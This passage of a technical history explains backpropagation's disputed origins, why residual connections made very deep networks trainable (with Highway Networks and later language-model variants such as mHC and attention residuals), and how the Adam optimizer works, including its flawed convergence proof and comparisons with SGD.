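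Griewank names many other inventors of the method, including Bernt Speelpenning, who arrived at it in 1980 while working on software that generates efficient code. He also says that Gerardi Ostrowski used it for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, though the publication he cites for this dates from 1971. Linnainmaa could still have been the first to publish the method, as Schmidhuber states, even if Ostrowski used it earlier.

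Paul Werbos came closest to connecting the method with neural networks before the 1980s. In *Backpropagation Through Time* (1990), he recalled presenting the idea to the Harvard faculty in 1972. They had doubts about the complicated calculations, so he proved a version of the chain rule that separates direct effects from the total effects that backpropagation computes. In his example, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. The direct effect of z₁ on z₃ is 3, but z₁ also acts through z₂, which adds 5 × 4 = 20, so the total effect is 23.

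Werbos first applied backpropagation in 1974, to a model for predicting nationalism and social communications. According to Olazaran, his thesis of that year commented on neural networks but did not apply the method to them. Werbos said that he had taken the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky turned him away. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had considered it trivial and impractical.

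Werbos explicitly suggested using the method to optimize networks of parallel units in a paper he presented in 1981 and published in 1982. He believed his ideas had reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after the group's work came out. Olazaran found no way to settle the matter.

David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France developed similar procedures at about the same time as Rumelhart's group. Both described theirs in 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues credited both in the letter but did not mention Linnainmaa, Werbos or the control engineers.

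### The dispute over the Honda Prize

This history became a public argument after Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize. Announcing the award, the University of Toronto credited Hinton's group with a "breakthrough approach" from 1986 that relied on backpropagation. In 2020 Schmidhuber published a critique listing six claims in Honda's press release that he considered false or misleading. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, he objected, among other things, to Honda crediting Hinton with inventing backpropagation.

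Hinton answered on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and acknowledged that the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history. Hinton did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method "could learn interesting internal representations", and said this demonstration made it popular.

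In his history, Schmidhuber similarly describes the 1986 work as an experimental analysis of a known method, which demonstrated that backpropagation can yield useful representations in hidden layers. But he argues that an earlier network had learned internal representations about two decades before the *Nature* letter. In 1967 Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training multilayer networks by stochastic gradient descent, and he and a student, Saito, trained the network, which had five layers, two of them adjustable.

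If so, the letter was not the first to present the algorithm or learned representations. Its contribution was to show a general method producing features that readers could inspect and understand, at a time when more researchers were ready to pay attention. In 1988 LeCun, who could have claimed some of the credit himself, said of the 1986 work, "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

It is harder to say how much of the change in attitude was due to the letter. Olazaran, a sociologist of science, calls backpropagation the last push that reopened a debate *Perceptrons* had helped to close, but he also describes other work that revived interest in neural networks in the early 1980s. Papert denied that the field had taken off because of backpropagation, and pointed out that computers of the 1960s could have run the same experiments. The family-tree experiment supports his second point,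 since at six operations per weight per example it took about half a billion operations, which the fastest computers of 1970 could have finished within an hour. But Schmidhuber notes that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper by 1985, so many more people could try the method.

Neural network researchers took up backpropagation quickly. In 1990 Werbos described it as the most widely used tool in the field and cited a network at AT&T that read handwritten ZIP codes. He said the book containing Rumelhart and colleagues' longer chapter had "played a pivotal role".

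The 1986 experiments did not convince everyone that backpropagation would work in networks with many layers. According to Schmidhuber, many researchers before 2010 thought that such networks first needed a stage of training without labels. His group then set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a deep network trained by plain backpropagation on graphics processors. Schmidhuber has an interest in this account because it includes his own group's work.

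### Has anything replaced it?

Backpropagation is still the standard way to train neural networks in 2026. Widely used packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use reverse-mode automatic differentiation, so a programmer normally writes only the forward calculation and the software works out the backward pass.

Hinton himself has proposed an alternative to backpropagation, partly because of the long-standing doubt that brains use it. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he replaced the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real examples, such as an image of a digit with the correct label, and the other uses false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real examples and weakly to the false ones, so it doesn't need derivatives from later layers.

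On MNIST, Hinton's forward-forward network reached an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation got a similar result in about 20. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best forward-forward network had an error rate of 41%, against 37% for backpropagation. Hinton concluded that forward-forward was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power consumption is not a concern, but he thought it might suit very low-power hardware or help to explain learning in the brain.

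Evolution strategies are a more serious competitor to backpropagation for fine-tuning. The program makes several copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well. This takes only forward passes, and it works even when the score is only right or wrong and has no useful derivative. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used the method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per step. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, these models did better than models fine-tuned with either of two standard reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation.

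Thirty trials are too few to measure billions of derivatives individually, so they give only a rough direction for the whole set of parameters. That is probably enough here because the models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had already acquired most of the abilities they needed in pretraining, which used backpropagation.

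## Why did residual connections make very deep networks trainable?

Backpropagation can compute the gradient of a network of any depth, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find good parameters. By 2015 the best image classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers, and adding more layers to an ordinary network could make it worse. Kaiming He and colleagues solved this problem by adding the input of each small group of layers to its output. The change adds almost no computation, and its effect is easy to measure. There is less agreement about why it works and who deserves the credit.

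### The degradation problem

The main experiment used ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation. Kaiming He and colleagues trained all their networks using SGD with momentum. They started with two plain networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before. Most layers were convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across the image to detect local patterns. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation pictures, and the 34-layer network did slightly worse, at 28.54%.

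The 34-layer network also had a higher error than the 18-layer network on the training pictures, from the beginning of training to the end. Overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training examples, therefore can't explain why it did worse on new pictures. Adding 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 18-layer network would produce a 34-layer network with the same error. Parameters that matched the shallower network's error therefore existed, but SGD did not find them, even with three times as many training steps.

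Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. They saw it again on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, where a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, and the error of a plain 110-layer network stayed above 60%. They cited two earlier reports of the problem, including the paper on Highway Networks, a rival design from the same year.

### Learning only the difference

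Passing an input on unchanged, known as the identity mapping, sounds easy but is an awkward task for ordinary layers. Each unit needs a weight of 1 on one input and 0 on all the others, and training has to reach this pattern from random starting values. He and colleagues suspected that this was where SGD struggled, so they changed what the layers had to learn. If the ideal output of a block of layers is H(x), the block learns only the difference between that output and its input, F(x) = H(x) − x. The network then adds the input back:

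y = F(x) + x

A residual block adds its input, x, to the output of its layers, F(x), which is the residual that gives the method its name. If the input is 3.0 and the ideal output is 3.1, the layers in a plain block have to produce 3.1, while those in a residual block have to produce only 0.1. A residual block copies its input if the weights of its layers are zero.

In the 34-layer residual network, or ResNet, each shortcut skips two convolutional layers. The team saw no advantage in a shortcut around a single layer. At a few points the network shrinks the image and increases the number of features, so x is too short to add to F(x), and the shortcut pads x with zeros. The padding adds no parameters, so the plain and residual networks have the same number of parameters and need nearly the same amount of computation. The table gives their error rates on the ImageNet validation images.

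| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up early training but hardly changed the final error. At 34 layers, they cut the error by 3.5 percentage points, and the deeper network beat the shallower one. The benefit therefore depends on depth, as expected if the shortcuts solve the degradation problem. He and colleagues also tried giving every shortcut its own weights, but this lowered the error only slightly further, to 24.19%, so simple copying accounts for most of the gain.

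The error kept falling as the networks got deeper, to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. These networks saved computation by using blocks of three layers, where the first reduces the number of features and the last restores it. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-add operations per picture, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. The combined predictions of six ResNets of different depths won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, meaning that the correct category was not among the five most likely predictions for 3.57% of the pictures. GoogLeNet, an entry from the year before, had a top-5 error of 6.66%.

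Depth also helped on CIFAR-10, up to a point. Test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% in the best of five runs at 110 layers. With residual connections, even a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

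### Vanishing gradients

The usual explanation for why residual connections work is that they stop gradients from vanishing. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves only about 0.003% of the gradient after 100 layers, and the earliest layers barely change. Factors above 1 cause exploding gradients instead. A factor of 1.1 makes the gradient almost 14,000 times larger over 100 layers.

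Adding a block's input x to its output F(x) adds 1 to the block's derivative. Suppose the derivative of F is 0.01 in each of 100 blocks. Without shortcuts, the product of the blocks' derivatives is 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. With shortcuts, each factor is 1.01 and the product is about 2.7.

For two blocks whose residual parts have derivatives a and b, the product of the factors is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 comes from the route that takes both shortcuts, and it helps keep the gradient from vanishing. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI shows in *Attention Residuals* (2026) that the product always contains this identity term, however many layers there are. The other terms can still cancel part of it. If F has a derivative of −0.1 in every block, each factor is 0.9 again and the gradient vanishes as before. The shortcut is most reliable when each block changes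 its input only slightly, which is roughly what He and colleagues observed. The layers in their ResNets produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and deeper ResNets produced smaller outputs still.

However, the same paper calls vanishing gradients an "unlikely" cause of the degradation problem. The plain networks already used another method that counters them, batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy had introduced earlier in 2015. For each feature, this method subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. If a feature takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four pictures, it becomes −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Two learned parameters then rescale and shift the result. Because this happens at every layer, the signal can't fade as it moves forward. Kaiming He and his colleagues also checked the gradients in their plain networks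 and found their sizes healthy. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge extremely slowly, and left the reason for future work.

### Later explanations

Even a gradient of reasonable size is a poor guide if the slope changes completely after a small step. Hao Li and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They moved the parameters of trained networks along two random directions and plotted the loss as a surface. For a 56-layer network without shortcuts, the surface was chaotic, with many peaks and valleys. With shortcuts, it looked like a smooth bowl. A 20-layer network had a fairly smooth surface even without shortcuts, which fits the finding that they hardly mattered at 18 layers. The chaotic surface explains degradation better than vanishing gradients do, although a two-dimensional plot shows very little of a space with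 several hundred thousand dimensions, one for each parameter.

Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie (2016) argued in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that a ResNet is less deep than it looks. A signal can go through each block or around it, so the 54 blocks of the 110-layer ResNet offer 2⁵⁴ routes, or about 18 quadrillion. Most of these routes pass through about half of the blocks. When the researchers deleted one block from a trained ResNet, the error usually hardly changed, while deleting one layer from a VGG network reduced the network's accuracy to chance. They also found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer ResNet came through routes only 10 to 34 layers long. On this view, residual connections avoid the problem of training long chains of layers rather than solve it. The comparison with an ensemble is loose, though, because the routes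 share weights instead of being separate models.

Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma (2019) tested whether residual networks need normalization. Without it, the signal can grow too large, because the shortcuts carry it forward and every block adds to it. If each addition is as large as the signal and unrelated to it, the signal's variance doubles at every block. In *Fixup Initialization*, they shrank the starting weights inside the blocks according to the network's depth and set the last layer of each block to zero. They could then train residual networks with as many as 10,000 layers without normalization. The networks needed a sensible scale at the start of training, and batch normalization is only one way to provide it.

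These three accounts are compatible. If every block begins as a small correction to its input, short routes carry most of the signal, and a small parameter change is less likely to have a very different effect after passing through dozens of layers.

### The LSTM, Highway Networks and the question of priority

Shortcuts of some kind are much older than ResNet. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" cites textbooks from the 1990s for connecting a network's input directly to its output. The argument over who came first concerns a more specific idea, letting a signal cross many steps without weakening. That argument begins with recurrent networks.

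A recurrent network that reads 100 tokens applies the same layer 100 times, so its gradients can vanish just as they do in a network with 100 layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, which Schmidhuber supervised. Their 1997 paper on the LSTM offered a solution, a memory cell that the network updates by addition:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here cₜ is the content of the cell at step t, gₜ is new information, and iₜ is an input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the new information enters. The old content has a fixed weight of 1, so a gradient can travel back along this path through any number of steps without shrinking. In 1999 Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate, which multiplies the old content by a number between 0 and 1 so that the cell can discard content that is no longer useful.

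In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the idea to networks with many different layers. Their layer computes

y = H(x) × T(x) + x × C(x)

where H(x) is the layer's ordinary output, T is a transform gate and C is a carry gate. For simplicity they set C = 1 − T, so a transform gate of 0.1 gives an output made of 10% new material and 90% old. The network learns its gates and computes them afresh for every input.

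They compared plain and Highway Networks of 10 to 100 layers on MNIST's handwritten digits. The gates need weights of their own, so the Highway layers had 50 units and the plain layers 71, to keep the numbers of parameters roughly equal. Only the plain networks got much worse with depth. In a longer paper that July, *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) reported that the loss of the 100-layer Highway Network was more than 100 times lower than that of a plain network of similar size.

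The ResNet paper followed in December. A decade later, when it had become the most-cited paper of the century, Schmidhuber (2025) published a timeline of the idea in *Who invented deep residual learning?*. He has long described ResNet as a Highway Network with open gates. If the gates T and C are both 1, the Highway formula becomes H(x) + x, the formula for a residual block.

Kaiming He and colleagues described Highway Networks as concurrent work and named three differences. Highway gates have parameters and depend on the data, while ResNet's shortcuts have no parameters. A gate can close a Highway shortcut, but a ResNet shortcut always passes on its whole input. Highway Networks also had not shown accuracy gains at extreme depths, such as more than 100 layers.

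Schmidhuber's algebra is correct for the general formula, but it does not describe the networks his group trained. Those networks set C = 1 − T, so the gates always add up to 1 and can't both be 1. The closest match sets both to one half, which gives half of ResNet's output.

This difference matters in a deep network. Highway Networks begin training with a negative bias on the transform gate, so that each layer mostly copies its input. Srivastava and colleagues examined a 50-layer MNIST network in which this bias started at −2. By itself, that bias sets the carry gate to about 0.88, so after 49 such layers the direct path retains 0.88⁴⁹ of the signal, or about 0.2%. A bias of −4, which they used for another data set, retains about 41%. A ResNet shortcut retains 100% at any depth and has no gate bias to set. In this respect, ResNet is closer to the 1997 LSTM memory cell, which also gives its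 old content a fixed weight of 1, than to the 2015 Highway Networks. That supports Schmidhuber's claim that the principle came from the LSTM, but weakens his claim that ResNet is just a special case of what his group tested in 2015.

The point about accuracy also holds. On CIFAR-10, the group's 19-layer Highway Network had an error of 7.54%, while a 32-layer one with about half as many parameters had 8.80%. The 100-layer comparison measured only how well the networks fitted their training data, and the May paper mentioned a 900-layer network that had not finished training. But no one had shown that Highway Networks could not benefit from such depths. The ResNets also used batch normalization, which the May paper does not mention, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the gap was due to the gates.

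Highway networks were published seven months before ResNet, though the ResNet paper calls them concurrent work and includes their results in its tables. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced highway networks, were the first of the two groups to train networks of 100 different layers by carrying the input past each one. Kaiming He and colleagues showed with ResNet that the gates in highway networks were unnecessary, and that the extra depth improved accuracy on a large and difficult task.

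### Residual connections in current language models

Language models have kept the residual connections of the original Transformer. Because each block adds its output to a running total, the numbers that reach any layer are the sum of the token's initial values and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Most current models normalize the input to each block and leave the running total alone, so the identity path stays intact. The drawback, as *Attention Residuals* points out, is that the total keeps growing, so later blocks have to produce larger and larger outputs to influence it.

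Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single running total with several parallel ones, called streams, usually four. Each block takes a weighted combination of the streams as input and adds its output back to them using another set of weights. A small matrix also mixes the streams between blocks, and the model learns all of these weights.

The mixing matrix replaces the identity path, which brings back the problem of repeated multiplication. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined effect of the matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. The loss jumped unexpectedly after around 12,000 training steps. They therefore required every entry in the matrix to be zero or more and every row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing can move a signal between streams without changing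 the total. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, streams of 4 and 2 become 3.8 and 2.2, which also sum to 6. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the total is preserved at any depth. In practice the matrices meet these constraints only approximately, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times.

DeepSeek calls this version manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It lowered the final loss by 0.021 compared with ordinary residual connections, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 2% more probability. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 43.8 to 51.0. Training took 6.7% longer.

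The constrained mixing may be unnecessary. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 15 billion parameters and got a loss of 1.678 with ordinary residual connections, 1.659 with mHC and 1.660 with four streams and no mixing. This seems to conflict with the DeepSeek experiments, in which mixing accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027, but Xie and colleagues added the mixing before the learned reading and writing weights, so they never measured those weights alone. Zhang and colleagues found that either the mixing or the learned weights alone gives most of the benefit. They prefer to leave out the mixing, which restores a fixed identity path within each stream. In their tests, mHC lengthened training by 7% to 27%, mainly because the processor must repeatedly move four streams in and out of memory. Their simplified version added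 2.4% at the largest size they tested.

Moonshot's attention residuals depart further from the 2015 design. Each layer takes a weighted average of the outputs of earlier layers, much as attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. The weights depend on the content, so a layer can draw heavily on one earlier layer and little on the others. To save memory, the practical version divides the network into about eight groups of layers, adds up outputs in the usual way within each group, and takes weighted averages of the groups' totals.

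In *Attention Residuals*, this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute, and lengthened training by less than 4%. In a model with 48 billion parameters, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by only 1.1 points, and the score on its harder version, MMLU-Pro, did not improve. In a smaller model, each layer still gave the most weight to the layer just before it, so much of the ordinary pattern remained after training, although the design did not require it.

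A test at another company, Yandex, supports the result. Its report on its own model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), says the method reduced loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised MMLU-Pro scores by about 3 points. The method may also have drawbacks. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that, in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it made attention concentrate even more on the first token and produced more extreme values inside the network.

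All of these improvements are small compared with that from the original residual connections. They lower a language model's loss by around 0.02, or about 1%, while the shortcuts of 2015 cut a 110-layer image classifier's error from above 60% to below 7%. They were still large enough for developers to adopt them in some of the biggest open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that use mHC, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another. Kimi (2026) built attention residuals into Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

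## What does Adam do that plain gradient descent does not?

Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its derivative, so parameters with tiny derivatives barely move. Adam, short for "adaptive moment estimation", divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent derivatives, which makes the steps similar in size. Adam and a later variant, AdamW, became the usual optimizers for language models, even though the convergence proof in the original paper was wrong and researchers still disagree about why the method works so well on Transformers.

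### The algorithm, line by line

For each parameter θ, the program stores two running averages, m and v, which both start at 0. At step t it takes the parameter's derivative, gₜ, and computes:

mₜ = β₁ × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) × gₜ

vₜ = β₂ × vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) × gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first line averages recent derivatives and the second averages their squares. The next two lines correct both averages for having started at 0, and the last line updates the parameter. Kingma and Ba suggested a learning rate α of 0.001, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these defaults, m mostly reflects the last 10 or so steps and v the last 1,000. The ε prevents division by zero.

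Suppose two parameters have derivatives of 0.001 and 10 at the first step. For the first parameter, m is 0.0001 and v is 10⁻⁹. The corrections divide these by 0.1 and 0.001, which gives 0.001 and 10⁻⁶. The square root of 10⁻⁶ is 0.001, so the ratio is 1 and the parameter moves by the learning rate, 0.001. For the second parameter, the corrected averages are 10 and 100, so the ratio is again 1 and the parameter also moves by 0.001. SGD with the same learning rate would move the two parameters by 0.000001 and 0.01, a ten-thousandfold difference.

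The size of later steps depends on how consistent the derivatives are. If a parameter's derivative is 1 at the first step and −1 at the second, the corrected m is only about −0.05 while the corrected v is still 1, so the second step is about a nineteenth the size of the first. Kingma and Ba compare the ratio m̂/√v̂ to a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio tends to fall near a minimum, where the derivatives often change sign, so the steps shrink automatically. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 leaves the steps almost unchanged, because the factor cancels in the division. This makes α easier to choose, since α roughly limits how far any parameter can move in one step.

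Adam corrects for starting v at 0 by dividing it by 1 − β₂ᵗ. After t steps, v is the sum of (1 − β₂) × β₂ᵗ⁻ⁱ × gᵢ² over all steps i from 1 to t. If the squared derivatives have the same expected value throughout, the expected value of v is that value times 1 − β₂ᵗ, so the division removes the bias. With the default settings, 1 − β₂ᵗ is 0.001 at the first step and about 0.63 after 1,000 steps. Without the two corrections, the first step would be about three times too large with these settings, and ten times too large with β₂ = 0.9999.

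Adam's main drawback is its memory use, because it stores two extra numbers for every parameter. At four bytes each, these take up 1.4 terabytes for a model the size of GPT-3.

Developers of language models have changed some of Adam's defaults. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists the settings for four models. Google trained BERT with the default β₂ = 0.999, but the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all chose 0.95, which shortens the memory of v to about 20 steps. OpenAI also capped the overall size of GPT-3's gradient and gradually lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak.

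### What Adam took from earlier optimizers

Most of these ingredients existed before Adam. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) traces SGD to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro and momentum to a 1964 paper by Polyak. Dividing by the size of past derivatives came from AdaGrad, which John Duchi and colleagues published in 2011. AdaGrad divides each derivative by the square root of the sum of its squares so far. This helps with rare features, such as a word that appears in few documents, because their parameters still take large steps when the feature appears. But the sum never shrinks, so training may slow down too early. If the derivative stays constant, the 10,000th step is a hundredth of the size of the first.

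Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton fixed this in RMSProp, which they presented in a 2012 online lecture. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average, so old derivatives count for less over time and the steps can grow again. Alex Graves used a version with momentum in 2013.

Kingma and Ba said they built Adam on AdaGrad and RMSProp. They added bias correction and applied momentum to the raw derivatives before dividing, whereas RMSProp with momentum divides first. They described Adam without bias correction as a version of RMSProp with momentum. Adam was therefore a small step from existing methods, and the paper's contribution was a robust combination of them with defaults that worked on several kinds of problem.

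In the Adam paper's experiments, a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits trained about equally fast with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. On film reviews, represented by which of 10,000 common words they contained, AdaGrad beat SGD by a large margin and Adam matched AdaGrad. Adam also trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each faster than the other methods tested.

The gain was smallest on a convolutional network that classified photographs from CIFAR-10. Adam and AdaGrad improved fastest at first, but over 45 passes through the data AdaGrad fell well behind, and Adam showed only a "marginal improvement" over SGD with momentum. Kingma and Ba noticed that v shrank almost to zero after a few passes, so ε dominated the denominator. Adam then divided every parameter's update by nearly the same number, which made it behave much like SGD with momentum.

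"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" tested the bias correction on a variational autoencoder. With β₂ close to 1, training without the correction became unstable, especially in the first few passes through the data.

### The proof that failed

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one. The proof concerned regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters. If average regret falls to zero, the optimizer eventually does as well on average as those parameters.

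*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identifies a mistake in Adam's convergence proof. The proof assumes that the learning rate divided by √v never rises. This holds for AdaGrad, where v is a running sum of squared derivatives and never falls. In Adam, v is a moving average, so it can fall as a large derivative fades from the average.

The counterexample from Reddi and colleagues has a single parameter x, limited to between −1 and 1. The loss is a straight line at every step, and its slope repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, where C is greater than 2. With C = 3, the slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the best value of x is −1. SGD reaches that value because each cycle moves x down by 3 units and up by 2. For Adam, they set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once v settles into its cycle, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.87 and moves x down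 by 1.05 units. It divides the two slopes of −1 by about 1.31 and 1.04, which moves x up by 0.76 and 0.97. The net movement is upward, so x ends at 1, the worst possible value.

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. Phuong and Phong found an error in AMSGrad's proof too, and offered repairs in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019). Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the counterexample to every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, using slopes no larger than 3. They also extended it to AdamW and newer optimizers.

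Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. One reason may be that the counterexamples use losses constructed for particular optimizer settings, whereas developers choose settings to fit their problem. For settings chosen to fit the problem, Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* that the average squared gradient with Adam shrinks towards zero under fairly weak assumptions about noise. Their theorem sets β₂ to 1 − 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. That would be 0.99999 for a run of 100,000 steps, like GPT-3's, so the theorem does not cover the 0.95 that OpenAI used.

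### Worse results on new data?

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that networks trained with Adam and similar adaptive methods do worse on new examples than those trained with SGD, even when their training loss is as low.

"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" first constructs a problem in which each example has a label of 1 or −1. One feature equals the label, two others always equal 1, and the remaining features are unique to that example. The adaptive methods give the first three features equal weights, so on a new example the two constant features outweigh the informative one and the classifier always predicts 1. SGD gives the informative feature enough weight to classify new examples correctly.

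Wilson and colleagues also compared optimizers on four practical tasks. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, against 9.60% for the best adaptive method, RMSProp. SGD also did best on text from *War and Peace* and on two tasks in analysing sentence structure, though sometimes narrowly. In one of the sentence tasks, its best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached 91.11 after six passes through the data, while SGD took 18 to match it.

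Part of the problem was weight decay, a common way to limit overfitting by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Software libraries usually implemented it by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this is equivalent to weight decay in SGD but not in Adam. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and the penalty adds 0.01 to each derivative. If the typical derivatives are 0.1 and 10, Adam divides the penalty's 0.01 by about 0.1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. The penalty then shrinks the first weight 100 times as fast as the second, although both should shrink at the same rate.

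AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks every weight directly by the same small fraction. In tests on CIFAR-10 and downsized ImageNet images, this reduced test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty and made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum. AdamW has largely replaced Adam in language models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Choi and colleagues challenged this comparison because Wilson and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left ε at its default. If ε is very large, √v̂ + ε is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum. In principle, then, fully tuned Adam can't do worse than SGD with momentum. To test whether the right settings can be found in practice, Choi and colleagues tuned every setting on seven combinations of network and data, with tens to hundreds of trials on each. The adaptive methods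 never did worse than SGD or momentum.

This counters the claim that Adam inherently generalizes worse. It is weaker evidence that Adam's scaling helps on images, because a very large ε mostly turns the scaling off. A team that can run only a few trials may still do better with SGD.

### Why does Adam beat SGD on language?

SGD remained competitive with Adam on images, but Adam usually does clearly better on language models. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this gap. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested many of them in one set of experiments in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026). They tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers and compared the final training loss on text, images, DNA and molecular graphs.

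One explanation for Adam's advantage is heavy-tailed noise, meaning that a few batches produce extremely large gradients. SGD takes a step proportional to each gradient, so an outlier can move the parameters much too far. Adam's division limits the size of the step. At the default settings, a parameter whose derivative jumps to a huge value after a long time at zero moves by only about 3.2 times the learning rate. However, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues showed in 2023 that Adam keeps its advantage when each step uses the whole data set, which removes the noise from sampling batches.

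In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues proposed that rare tokens cause the gap between Adam and SGD. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. Rare tokens contribute little to the average gradient, and SGD reduced the loss on them more slowly than the loss on common tokens. Adam's scaling gives larger steps to the parameters tied to rare tokens. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on the human genome with a vocabulary of only five tokens, four of them about equally common and the fifth rarer. Adam still did better than SGD, so rare tokens can't be necessary for the gap, though they may widen it in ordinary text.

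Others attribute Adam's advantage to differences in curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes, between parameters. If the curvature is 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02, and a rate that low makes progress very slow along the flatter direction. Adam can take steps of similar size along both. Yushun Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that curvature differs more between the blocks of a Transformer than between the layers of a convolutional network.

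The 2026 experiments complicate this account. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced the attention in a 50-million-parameter language model with convolutions, SGD's final loss was still about 10% higher than Adam's, compared with 8% for the original Transformer. Attention therefore does not cause the gap, although other parts of both models could still make the curvature uneven. SGD could also beat Adam on a Transformer that classified images. Even replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, shifted the comparison in Adam's favour.

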